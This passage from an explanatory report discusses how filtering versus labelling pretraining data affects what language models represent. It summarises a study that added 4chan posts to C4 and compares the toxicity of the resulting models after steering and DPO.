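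Labelling encourages the model to represent the score, whereas filtering does not. Every document in filtered data has passed, so the model doesn't need to distinguish passing documents from failing ones, as it must with labelled data to predict the markers and the text that follows them. In that respect a model trained on labelled data is closer to score-seeking, although it aims for a high score only when a user asks for "good" text. Using graded labels instead of two markers would add a risk, because a user could request a score higher than that of any training document and the model would have to extrapolate.

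### Training on toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what a model gains from text that a filter would remove. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, to C4, whose developers had already removed pages containing banned words. The researchers kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in five-point steps. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture, each on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

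They suspected that a model that sees little toxic text won't learn a distinct representation of toxicity. To test the general idea, they trained tiny networks to store twelve features in four dimensions, which forced features to share directions. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other feature's. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and adding examples of them reduced the difference.

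Simple classifiers, called probes, were trained to detect toxic text from the language models' internal activity. They were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none, and they were especially accurate in more parts of the network.

The researchers then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, shifts the model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text as a check on its general ability. Lower is better in every column.

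| 4chan share and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10%, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 0%, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10%, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

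Before treatment, the model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model, as one would expect of an imitator. After treatment, it is usually less toxic. Stronger steering damages the model more, so the fairest comparison for steering is between rows with similar losses. The model with 4chan data does much better here on ToxiGen, but the two models are about equal on RealToxicityPrompts. The researchers trained their probes on ToxiGen text, which may be why steering helps more on that test. With DPO, which doesn't use the probes, the model with 4chan data does better on both tests.

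With steering, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% toxic text and rose at higher proportions. Adding the 4chan posts made little difference after ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data, lowering ToxiGen toxicity only from 39.3 to 37.6. The researchers also attacked the strongly steered models with 200 automatically optimized prompts. The attack succeeded 46% of the time on the model trained without 4chan posts and 38.5% of the time on the one trained with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

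In this experiment, the extra toxic data gave the model a clearer representation of toxicity, but the untreated model also wrote more toxic text, because that is what its training data contained. So a model can represent a trait that people score without acting to improve its score. A researcher who found a quality score encoded inside a model would still have to show that the model uses it to choose what to write.

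Removing toxic text may harm a model less than these results suggest. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that filtering out the most toxic 9% of The Pile lowered the trained model's scores for identifying toxicity by only about 1%, while lowering its measured tendency to produce toxic text by 18%.
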